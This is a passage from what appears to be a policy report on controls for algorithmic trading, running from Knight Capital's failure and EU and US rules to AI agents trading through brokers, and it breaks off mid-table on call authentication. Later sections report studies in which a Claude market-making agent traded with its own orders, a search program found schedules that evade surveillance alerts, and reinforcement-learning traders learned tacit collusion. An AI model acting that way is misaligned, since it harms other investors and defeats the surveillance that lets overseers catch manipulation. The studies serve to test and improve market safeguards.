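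Before the incident, Knight had reviewed its controls when the market access rule took effect in 2011, but staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error. After the test-data accident of 2011, Knight had fixed the system involved but had not looked more broadly at how it prevented erroneous orders.

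### Halting a whole market

A kill switch stops one firm or program, while a trading halt stops everyone from trading a particular share, or sometimes a whole market, no matter who caused the trouble. Halts are therefore useful in cases like the flash crash, when the program that started the selling had not malfunctioned and a kill switch would have had no obvious target. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

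Halting trading in a stock is a poor way to deal with a runaway program. If exchanges had halted one of the stocks Knight was trading, its router could have kept trading the other 153, and might have resumed trading the first when the halt ended.

EU trading venues must run automatic circuit breakers throughout trading hours, which can pause trading or reject trades outside a price range. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) proposes that venues should normally measure price moves in two ways. A dynamic limit compares the price with a recent one, while a static limit uses a reference that changes less often, such as the price at the last auction. Suppose a share opens at €100 and then falls by 1% at a time. A dynamic limit of 3% might never be triggered, but a static limit of 10% would apply once the price fell below €90.

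Traders can still get around a halt on one venue by using another. Under EU law, a venue with a large share of the trading in a security must notify regulators when it halts that trading, so that they can decide whether other venues should do the same. A 2024 amendment, prompted by the energy crisis of 2022, requires venues to be able to halt trading in emergencies as well as after sharp price moves. It also requires regulators to have the power to intervene if a venue fails to act when trading becomes disorderly.

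### What stopping leaves behind

Cancelling orders does not undo trades already made. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions, which it had to close at whatever prices it could get. EU venues must be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases, but a firm cannot rely on this, as Citigroup found in 2022. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan in advance how they will manage open positions after a shutdown.

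Stopping a program can also leave a position only partly hedged. Suppose a market maker has bought $20 million of shares and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall in prices. If someone uses the kill switch when it has sold only $8 million of futures, the other $12 million is unprotected, and a 3% fall would cost the firm $360,000. The firm could let the program keep sending orders that reduce risk, but a faulty program may miscalculate its position and send the wrong hedges. It is safer for a person to place them through a separate system, which the firm has to set up and test beforehand.

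A more serious objection is that stopping a program can harm other traders. Market makers provide many of the orders that others trade against, and if enough of them stop at once, sellers may find no buyers. The official staff report on the flash crash found that many firms' automated systems paused when prices fell sharply, and that some firms then withdrew from trading entirely. With so few real orders left, some shares traded for as little as a cent. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses made individual shares fall further.

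This evidence comes from one afternoon and concerns firms reacting to falling prices, not firms shutting down faulty programs. Some traders also stayed in the market, including the high-frequency traders in Kirilenko and colleagues' study. Many firms would probably use their kill switches at once only if they shared a problem, such as bad data from the same supplier.

The EU's RTS 6 addresses this danger by requiring firms to be able to shut a program down without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures where a single button controls a whole system. But a gradual shutdown is hard to reconcile with the need for speed, since every minute of delay cost Knight about $10 million. Stopping only the faulty program does more to resolve this conflict than stopping everything slowly. Disconnecting Knight's router would have removed a system that normally handled 1% or slightly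 more of US share trading, while disconnecting the entire firm would have removed about 10%.

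## Supervising the gatekeepers and measuring the results

Knight Capital's chief executive certified its controls less than five months before its router failed, so a regulator can't rely on a firm's certification. Regulators also examine individual firms, compare groups of firms on a single subject, and fine those that break the rules. These methods produce a good deal of evidence about whether firms have controls and maintain them, but much less about whether faulty programs now do less harm.

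### How regulators check

In the United States, examiners rely mainly on the broker's record of its annual review. The SEC let brokers put the chief executive's certificate in the same document as the general compliance certificate that FINRA already required. This saves paperwork but probably makes it easier to sign both certificates without much thought.

The UK kept the RTS 6 requirements after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows how a regulator can use the self-assessments that firms write under them. The FCA chose ten principal trading firms, which trade their own money, and read each one's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. Officials checked whether the firm had covered every part of RTS 6 and what evidence it had for its conclusions. They then requested data and met the firms to examine particular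 areas. Afterwards the FCA gave each firm individual feedback and, where it thought necessary, required attestations, which are formal assurances that the firm has dealt with a problem or will do so.

This method takes little work for officials because the firm writes most of the assessment and they check it for gaps. Some firms had left out whole subjects, such as IT outsourcing or the training of compliance staff. But a well-written assessment can still describe a control that doesn't work.

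ESMA's joint exercise covered more countries in less depth. National regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of investment firms after the flash crash of May 2022, according to ESMA (2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024), the questions covered how firms set their pre-trade limits and used hard and soft blocks, how those limits fitted with their credit and risk limits, who oversaw the controls, and what happened when a firm outsourced trading to a country outside the EU. Finland's regulator picked its respondents from the firms that had notified it that they traded by algorithm, so the notification duty at least helps regulators find firms to question. Because a questionnaire records a firm's own account of its controls, an examiner learns more by watching the firm enter an absurd order in a test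 system.

### Faults that recur

Most firms now have the basic checks. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it reviewed, and ESMA found controls at most of the firms it examined. This is an improvement on the US market of 2010, when some brokers let orders through without any check. The remaining faults mostly concern how firms set and supervise the controls, and several of these faults also contributed to the accidents of a decade ago.

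Unreasonable limits are the most familiar problem. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists them among its findings, along with poor control over changes to limits during the day. A client may need a higher credit limit for one large trade. Some firms raise the limit without approval or a written reason, and some don't make sure it goes back down. Citigroup left its price control loose for two years in this way. FINRA recommends checking any automatic process that restores the old limit, because that can fail too.

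Some firms also exempt whole types of order from their price controls, and Knight's price check had a similar gap. One exempted type is the limit-on-close order, which trades only in the closing auction and only at a stated price or better. Traders often price these orders aggressively on purpose, so an ordinary collar would refuse many legitimate ones. A wider collar would let these through and still stop the worst errors.

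FINRA also found firms that relied on several separate control systems and never checked the total across them. A client of such a firm can send too many messages overall without breaking the limit on any one connection.

Reliance on other people's tools was a concern when the SEC wrote the rule, and it still is. FINRA found brokers that did not understand how their suppliers' controls worked. Other brokers let an exchange or alternative trading system set their financial limits without their involvement, which breaks the requirement of direct and exclusive control. In the UK, some firms that used third-party algorithms did not properly understand how the supplier had developed them and relied on the supplier for simulation testing.

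Compliance and risk staff are supposed to challenge the traders, but they are often not in a position to do so. The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025), Finland's part of the ESMA exercise, found that compliance staff at some firms seemed to have no role in the controls. At one firm, even the risk managers had no role, and the business side alone handled the controls and the alerts they produced. The Finnish regulator attributed the differences between firms mainly to their size and the kind of trading they did. The FCA found that compliance staff had strong technical knowledge at some firms but a weak grasp of the controls at others.

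In the UK, the FCA found that firms' annual self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. Some firms had brought in outside auditors, who often gave them a list of things to fix. In the United States, FINRA still finds firms that cannot show which systems, controls and limits they reviewed.

These findings are a better guide to what goes wrong than to how often. FINRA doesn't give the number of firms with each fault, and the FCA mostly writes of "some" or "many" firms in a sample of ten. ESMA's announcement of its results, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025), contains no figures. The findings also don't show whether the faults are becoming rarer. The FCA sampled only firms trading for themselves, so its review provides little evidence of how well brokers check their clients.

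National regulators differ as well. ESMA's 2026 briefing concentrates on areas where their supervision had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026). The briefing has no "comply or explain" mechanism (law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*), so a national regulator that prefers a looser approach does not have to justify it.

### Do the fines deter?

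Firms paid about $80 million in fines in the first ten years of the US rule, according to *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021). Knight's $12 million and Merrill Lynch's $12.5 million would make up about 30% of that. Spread over the 1,375 firms the SEC expected the rule to cover, the total comes to about $5,800 per firm per year, whereas the SEC estimated that compliance would cost a little over $80,000 a year. If fines were the only consideration, the average firm would have saved money by ignoring the rule.

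The average exaggerates the problem, because a careless firm is much more likely to be caught than a careful one. A firm can also lose its registration, and a runaway program can cost it far more than any fine, as Knight's did. But deterrence has to come mostly from fines when the main danger is to other investors.

British regulators fined Citigroup twice in 2024, for a total of £61.6 million (then about $78 million). That is nearly as much as all US firms paid under the market access rule in its first decade.

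A firm also has to believe that the regulator will act. FINRA took more than 1,300 actions in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. In 2025 it reported 431, down from 552 the year before, according to an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, reported in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Total fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but only because of one $26 million fine on the broker Robinhood, for failures that included not supervising the social media influencers it paid. Most of these cases probably had nothing to do with market access, and the drop in their number could mean better behaviour or less policing. One of the analysts attributed the drop partly to a strong stock market.

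Bashur and Eckert complain that the SEC's rule has become a textbook example of "regulation by enforcement". The rule requires reasonable limits but gives no figures, so firms have had to learn what is reasonable from scattered, informal guidance and from penalties on their competitors. A fixed figure would be worse, because clients differ too much. Detailed guidance like that ESMA has now published gives firms more warning while still letting the regulator judge each case.

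### What compliance costs

The SEC based its cost estimate on a small amount of work per firm. It expected the average broker to spend 150 hours adapting its systems, or about $35,000 if it outsourced the work, and then 115 hours or $26,800 a year maintaining them. Hardware and software would add about $16,000 at first and $20,500 a year. A broker that rented its controls would pay a supplier about $3,000 a month for one connection to a trading venue and $1,000 a month for each extra connection to the same venue. Two connections to each of two venues would cost $96,000 a year.

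The commenters who expected much higher costs were counting the price of outside suppliers, which one put at more than $1 million a year and another at more than $2 million. The SEC accepted that a broker relying on naked access might need a whole new system, so its average is a poor guide to costs at the firms the rule was mainly meant to change. The SEC's figures were also forecasts made before anyone had to comply.

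Some traders worried more about lost speed than about the expense. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) reports that on the day the last part of the rule took effect, Adam Afshar, head of a trading firm that used artificial intelligence, warned of a "two-tier market" in which brokers trade fast and their customers more slowly. Market participants also told Flanagan that the rule might favour firms with better technology, which could run the same checks with less delay. Commenters had already predicted to the SEC that some fast traders would register as brokers to avoid the delay and, conversely, that small ones would leave the market. The SEC thought the two effects might cancel out but could not estimate either.

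### The end of naked access as an experiment

Most of the rule took effect on 14 July 2011, but brokers had until 30 November to start checking clients' orders against credit and capital limits. To measure how these checks affected trading, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, compared trading before and after the November deadline. The regulator chose the date, so a sudden change in trading at that point is more likely to come from the rule than a gradual change over several years would be.

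They used 120 US stocks, 40 each from large, medium and small companies, from October 2011 to January 2012. For each stock *i* on day *t*, they estimated an equation of this form:

*y(i,t) = a(i) + trend(t) + b × POST(t) + controls(i,t) + error(i,t)*

*y* is the outcome, such as trading costs, and *a(i)* is its usual level for the stock. *POST* is 0 before the deadline and 1 after it. The controls are the stock's price, volatility and trading volume. *b* is the change in *y* after the deadline that the other terms don't account for.

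Their main measure of cost was the effective spread, the difference between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best available buying and selling prices. If an investor buys at $20.01 when the midpoint is $20.00, the effective spread is one cent. If the midpoint then rises to $20.006, the market maker who sold at $20.01 keeps only 0.4 cents. The other 0.6 cents is the price impact, which tends to be larger when market makers trade with people who have newer information.

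Their *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* gives these changes after the deadline:

| Measure | All stocks | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that hit a new best quote after 100–200 microseconds, percentage points | −2.1 | −0.7 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
| Trades that took more than 900 microseconds, percentage points | +2.5 | +1.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| Price impact after five seconds, % of price | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.007 |
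| Effective spread, % of price | −0.004 | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The first two rows show the delay. Fewer traders hit a new quote within a fifth of a millisecond of its appearance, and more took almost a millisecond or longer. Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that the checks had slowed orders and driven out some strategies that depended on speed. The numbers of quotes and trades fell by about 15% to 25%. Market makers on Nasdaq were more often able to change or withdraw a quote within three milliseconds of a trade on another exchange. They lost less to faster traders, but competition made them pass on the whole saving, so the part of the spread they kept did not change significantly.

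The average effective spread was 0.067% of the price, so it fell by about 6%. That saves 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. If the saving held for all US shares, it would cover the SEC's estimated annual compliance cost of $113 million after about $2.8 trillion of trades, or about $5.6 trillion at the smaller saving for large stocks. Annual US trading far exceeds both amounts. But part of the saving is money that fast traders used to make, so it isn't all a gain to the economy.

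Several checks support the result. The economists found no significant change around 30 November 2012, which makes an ordinary year-end effect unlikely. Trading costs in the medium and small US stocks fell relative to those of similar Canadian companies not listed in the United States. Price impact did not fall in July 2011, when the other parts of the rule took effect, which suggests that the credit checks and their delay caused the later fall.

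The estimate is still uncertain, partly because the deadline applied to every US stock at once, leaving no American comparison group. The Canadian comparison leaves out large companies and uses a cruder measure of cost based on daily prices. Markets were also becoming calmer during those months, which tends to lower trading costs by itself, and the controls for volatility may not remove the whole effect. The size of the estimate also seems to depend on the method. Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013) quoted what appears to be an early draft, in which effective spreads fell by 9.6%.

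The study also covers only four months, and brokers have had years since then to make their checks faster. More importantly, it measured trading costs, not the number of accidents. Costs fell because the checks slowed some traders down, and a delay without any checks might have had the same effect. Afshar was probably right that some customers would lose speed, but trading became cheaper for others, and the study gives no reason to expect the damage he feared.

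### Which programs the EU rules cover

The study found that a small delay hurt one kind of fast trader and helped another. This fits Martins Pereira's argument, in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), that EU law wrongly treats high-frequency trading as a single activity. A market maker and a trader who profits from market makers' outdated prices may both send thousands of messages a second, but they affect the market differently. EU law imposes heavy requirements on both. Martins Pereira proposes dropping the high-frequency category. All firms that trade their own money with direct access to the market would instead follow the rules that algorithmic traders really need.

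One practical argument for the EU's approach is that a regulator can count messages from an exchange's records. To decide whether a firm's strategy deserves lighter treatment, the regulator would have to study that strategy, and firms would have a strong incentive to describe themselves as market makers. Martins Pereira's proposal also avoids this problem, because it depends on how a firm reaches the market rather than what it does there.

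Her other main criticism concerns execution algorithms, which carry out trades that someone has already decided on. She argues that lawmakers left out the simpler ones because they wrongly assumed that these carry less risk. Knight's accident supports her point about risk, since the program that failed was a router with no investment strategy of its own. It is a weaker example of the gap in the law, because the router also split orders into smaller ones and so would probably count as algorithmic trading under the EU definition. ESMA has recently insisted that "smart" routers are covered, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

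Martins Pereira also thinks that lawmakers exaggerated how much algorithms had increased the risk of market manipulation, and would remove the wording that lawmakers added to the EU's definition of manipulation. But in the same thesis, Martins Pereira praises the regime's structure and its ability to deal with many of the risks, and proposes small changes instead of a new system.

### Accidents that did not happen

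The main purpose of the controls is to prevent rare disasters, and nobody can observe a disaster that a control prevented. Counting the disasters that still happen doesn't help much. Suppose a market without controls averages two disasters a decade. By chance alone, it would have one or none in about 41% of decades. A regulator that introduced controls and then saw one disaster in ten years could not tell from that count whether the controls had worked.

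Even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to checks by brokers, because US exchanges began to apply price bands to individual shares in 2013, and these limit the damage from a bad order whether or not the broker checked it. The accidents that did happen are also hard to interpret. Knight failed while the rule was in force, but it had no working limit on the account, so its failure is little evidence of what a working limit would achieve.

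The orders that controls block are more direct evidence. In May 2022, Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken basket by value, and those sales would certainly have made the crash worse. ESMA expects firms to keep records of triggered controls. Regulators could collect these records and ask firms to note which blocked orders were real mistakes. They would also have to collect the limits, because a firm can block fewer orders by raising its limits.

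## AI agents that trade through brokers

In May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker used mostly by small investors, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. These agents run on large language models, which can read news and follow written instructions, so a customer can automate a strategy by describing it in a sentence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood had more than 150,000 such accounts by September. It also lists Composer, RockAlpha and Nof1.ai as services where such agents manage real money or serve retail customers. Every US share order from these agents reaches the exchange through a broker-dealer, so Rule 15c3-5 already applies to it.

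### How an agent connects and who approves a trade

The customer first chooses an AI platform, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and gives it the address of Robinhood's server. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use external services. The customer then logs in and opens a separate account for the agent, as Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains. The agent can trade only in that account, so if it buys shares with cash, it can lose no more than the customer has deposited there. But it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, and Finder warns that this data leaves Robinhood and goes to the AI provider.

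Customers can approve each order or let the agent trade without asking, an option that Robinhood offered from the start, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. Robinhood also lets customers build agents inside its own app, and approvals for these are on by default. At launch, agents could trade only shares (The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*), but Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2026) quoted a Robinhood vice-president who described the first users as early adopters the company wanted to learn from.

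Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. Disconnecting works as a kill switch only if it also cancels the agent's open orders and the customer notices the problem in time. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. Asking the customer to approve trades has the same weakness as any soft block, because a customer who gets many requests a day will probably start accepting them without reading them.

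Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade the agent places, but they don't release any broker from its duties under the market access rule. If an agent orders 50,000 shares instead of 50, the customer may have to bear the loss, but the broker that sent the order to the exchange will still have to explain why its size limit didn't block the order.

### Which controls still work

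Price, size and credit checks work on an agent's orders as they do on any others. An agent that misreads "$500" as "500 shares" makes the kind of mistake these checks were designed to catch.

Controls that depend on someone understanding the program, such as testing, are harder to apply to AI agents. A conventional program normally does the same thing each time it gets the same data, but a language model may not. Past crises are also a poor test, because the model's training data may include accounts of them. Wang and Saxena gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. When the report named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of its decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. A firm that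 tested its agent on the original post would have greatly overestimated how careful it was.

It is also unclear who should test an AI agent that trades through a retail broker. The customer wrote the instruction, an AI company built the model, and the broker may have seen neither before the first order arrives. India's rules, which separate investors who write a program from vendors who sell one, would be hard to apply here.

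The AI company can also replace the model while the customer's instructions stay the same. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, note that a supplier's upgrade can alter a strategy's results without setting off an alert, because no single component has broken. They suggest monitoring the covariance between a strategy's costs and its decisions, which measures how the two move together. A firm can calculate this from its records without seeing inside the model, and a shift from its level during validation suggests that the strategy has changed. This is a sensible way to detect a material change when nobody can compare the old code with the new, but Aldridge and Krawciw have demonstrated it only on synthetic data.

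Language models can give written explanations for their orders, which older trading programs could not, but a plausible explanation may not describe what actually caused the order. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch triggered by signals inside the model instead of the confidence it reports, but a broker whose customers bring their own agents usually has no access to those signals.

AI agents may make manipulation easier to prove in some cases and harder in others. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card features*. If a customer told an agent to post false orders, those instructions would be unusually good evidence of intent. If the customer asked only for profit and the agent placed the same orders on its own, an investigator would have the pattern of orders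 but might find nobody who planned it.

### Four hundred agents and a fake headline

A broker's checks on one agent do little about many agents making the same decision. In the first stage of a two-stage study of this problem, Wang and Saxena asked three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini, what to do with a holding of 300 shares. Each model received 108 market situations three times. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. When the report was included, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole holding.

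The models differed more when there was no news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought.

The researchers then built a simulated market for one share worth $100 and gave each agent 300 shares. Agents decided once every four minutes, because that was about how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, needed for a decision. The price moved each second according to

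*price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise*

where λ is the price impact of one share, which rises when the market is volatile. Other traders, who know the share's value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is too low. If someone sells steadily at *s* shares a second, the price therefore settles about *s*/80 dollars below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means 200 a second and a fall of about $2.50, close to the 2.6% in the simulation. The speed of selling thus matters as much as the amount. Four hundred agents own the same 120,000 shares, but after the fake headline they sold within about four minutes, and the price fell by 9.6%.

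The table gives the average maximum percentage fall in price for agents that behaved like DeepSeek. The "sale" is the ten-minute one just described, and the "crash" is a faster sale of 220,000 shares, which the researchers modelled on the 2010 flash crash.

| Setting | Fake headline | Sale | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| With US exchanges' price bands | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
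| With a second source required for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| With hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| With a fast stop | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| With a fast stop and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The fast stop freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and halt any agent that has lost 3%. Both work without the language model. Together they eliminated the crashes that the agents had caused and kept the agents from worsening the crash that began elsewhere.

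The exchange's own price bands did much less. They did not pause trading after the fake headline in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because four minutes of selling also lowered the five-minute average price used to set the bands.

The design of a hard limit matters. The researchers also tried a stop-loss, which sells an agent's shares once the agent has lost 3%. Each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half. A loss limit for agents should stop them from trading without selling the shares they hold.

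The usual pre-trade controls would have let these orders through, because a customer who sells 300 shares they own at the market price breaks no sensible limit on price, size or credit. An attacker who had bet on a fall in the price could have profited just by publishing the headline, without hacking an agent.

The simulation probably makes such crashes look easier to cause than they are. Every agent traded the same stock, and in most tests they all made decisions at the same interval. When the intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same stock and use the same model to make their decisions.

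The simulation may also overstate how well the controls work, because its value traders always bought when the price was low, whereas many real ones withdrew during the flash crash. The fast stop also interrupted trading in calm markets. It stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times an hour for ten minutes each time, or 24 minutes of every hour. A looser trigger reduced this to 1.5 times an hour and still gave most of the protection.

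### What compliance checks catch and cost

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines how single agents behave in 1,680 simulated trading sessions, using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some agents had to buy 40 lots (blocks of shares) cheaply, and others acted as market makers. The researchers compared sessions with and without "gates", which reject orders before they reach the market, and used separate software to look for suspicious patterns afterwards.

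The buying agents triggered no alerts. Every alert among the market makers was for a self-match, in which the agent traded with its own earlier order. Without gates or a reminder about conduct, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder cut the number to 2 without clearly reducing trading. The same reminder made Haiku trade less and had no measurable benefit, since Haiku rarely matched its own orders.

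The gates eliminated self-matches by rejecting any order that would cause one. They also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of that reduction had little to do with preventing self-matches, because 63 of the 89 rejected orders broke a limit on the number of prices at which an agent could quote, and only 16 would have caused self-matches. A broker could probably loosen the quoting limit for an honest market maker and still block self-matches.

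A gate can also make an alert impossible to trigger. Suppose the best available quotes are for 20 lots. The gate caps an agent's open orders on one side at twice the quoted size, or 40 lots, and the surveillance software raises an alert for large combined orders at three times the quoted size, or 60 lots. Because the gate stops agents at 40 lots, the alert never triggers, however the agent behaves. A supervisor who sees no alerts therefore needs to know how many orders the gate rejected, and why.

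Nandi and colleagues also wrote a program to search for ways around the surveillance rules. In a market without gates, it found a schedule that gained about 81% as much from moving the price as a cruder scheme did, without setting off any alerts. Under this schedule, the program cancelled its first large order before posting a second, so the surveillance software never detected a suspicious combination. A detector trained on similar schemes flagged all 2,400 manipulative test sessions, but also 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. The detector would probably do worse against kinds of manipulation it had not been trained on.

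When asked to find such schedules itself, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. The refusals are reassuring about Sonnet but of little use as a market control, because a simple search program had already found such schedules.

### Trading agents that learn to collude

Surveillance is harder when each agent follows the rules and the harm comes from what several of them have learned. Dou and colleagues (2025), whose work Aldridge and Krawciw summarise, studied trading programs that use reinforcement learning, which means they improve by trial and reward. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they still learned to make more profit than competition would allow.

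Suppose two trading programs have information that a share priced at $20 is worth $21. If both buy aggressively, the price quickly reaches $21 and little profit remains, but if both buy slowly, they can keep buying at low prices for longer. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which programs settle on the slow approach. In one, a price move that suggests someone has bought too much sets off a period of aggressive trading, which lowers everyone's profits and so discourages overbuying. The other is a flaw in how the programs learn. A program tries an aggressive trade, gets a poor result by chance, and stops making such trades too soon to discover that they are usually profitable.

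Other investors lose either way, because prices reflect less of what informed traders know and trading becomes harder. Yet each order is an ordinary purchase of reasonable size by a trader with enough credit, so a broker checking orders one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. An investigator looking for an agreement will not find one, and even a review of the program's instructions would show nothing wrong.

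So far this evidence comes from theory and simulation of programs that learn from their own trading profits. An ordinary chatbot connected to a brokerage account does not normally learn this way, so the finding applies more directly to professional firms that retrain models on trading results. Dou's later work found that planning agents can learn to create and exploit price bubbles when many other investors follow price trends. Detecting such behaviour would take data on many traders over long periods, which exchanges and regulators are more likely to have than a broker.

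### What regulators have said

Regulators' statements in 2026 identified most of these problems but contained few new requirements. In mid-2026 Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents at registered brokers. They asked about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior", which Wang and Saxena later simulated.

The Bank of England warned at about the same time that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown. It also considers human approval unrealistic at trading speed. That is clearly right for a program that sends hundreds of orders a second, but less so for a retail agent that trades twice a day. Approval might even help in a panic, because customers would respond at different times, which would spread out their sales. But many customers turn approvals off, so it would not be a reliable safeguard.

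ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. The Act's strictest requirements therefore do not apply to it, and a firm's main duties still come from MiFID II and RTS 6.

The CFTC (2026) chose to hold a series of public roundtables on new financial technology. The first, on 28 October, included a session on whether and how the agency's rules should apply when agents trade for market participants (EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026)). The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on the cryptocurrency Ether and spends them on groceries. He asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for the agent's actions, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions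 for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026)).

Selig also said that agents could give small traders the kind of risk management that institutions have, but that those built on similar models might trade alike. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). His question about the customer's identity is easy to answer when an agent trades through Robinhood, which opened the account, but difficult when the agent holds the assets itself and no broker is involved.

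### Are the existing rules enough?

The argument for keeping the current rules is that brokers can already check an agent's orders with their existing systems. A new regime for "AI trading" would have to define AI, and customers could avoid it by having a language model write a conventional trading program. Brokers and AI companies have an interest in this argument, since brokers want more trading and AI companies sell subscriptions to the agents, but it is still a good argument when applied to single orders.

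Those who want more controls argue that firms are unprepared. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working governance framework for AI agents, but the figure comes from a LinkedIn poll open to anyone. Their count from regulatory filings is more reliable, and it shows that 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy on governing it. Aldridge and Krawciw declare no competing interests, though their paper lists contact addresses at two private firms, AbleAlpha and AbleMarkets. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

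Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had released their code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. They conclude that these designs fall below the standard for ordinary algorithms. Their conclusion is a fair warning to anyone who copies the code, but the law requires the broker to set limits, and those apply even if the agent has none of its own.

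The existing rules are weakest against many agents selling at once. A broker could add a fast stop and a loss limit for its agent accounts without waiting for a new law, because both need only market prices and the customer's own positions. But a broker that froze its customers' agents several times a day might lose those customers to a competitor that did not. The SEC made its 2010 rule binding on every broker for much the same reason.

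A common rule would also work better if it responded to the market price instead of the number of agents at each firm. In the simulation, 100 agents caused a crash in only 2% of runs after the fake headline, while 400 did so in every run. If the 400 agents were split evenly among five brokers, each broker would see the price fall but would have only 80 agents, too few to look dangerous.

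## What happened on networks that are harder to gate

Regulators can impose a common rule on trading agents because every US share order has to go through a broker. Two other networks that are harder to gate have also had to deal with cheap automation. Every US phone call passes through a carrier, but the regulator lists nearly eight times as many carriers as there were brokers in the SEC's 2010 count, and some carriers make money from calls that almost nobody wants. Decentralised crypto exchanges have no brokers, and anyone's program can trade on them directly.

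### How carriers vouch for a call

Robocalls are calls that software dials, usually to play a recorded or artificial voice. The software is cheap, and callers can also "spoof" a number, which means making the phone display a false one. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to make carriers authenticate the numbers on calls. The system they use is called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how it works:

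1. The caller's carrier decides how much it knows about the caller and the caller's right to use the number.
2. The carrier attaches a digitally signed message to the call, containing its own name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C.
3. Any carriers in between pass the message along with the call.
4. The receiving carrier checks the signature with a public key, which shows who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it.
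5. The receiving carrier can then use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

To sign calls, a carrier must get a token from the industry body that governs the system, then use it to get a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers.

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, collects data from hundreds of carriers on the calls they receive. The last column below comes from its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

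| Grade | What the signing carrier asserts | Share of calls received |
|---|---|---|
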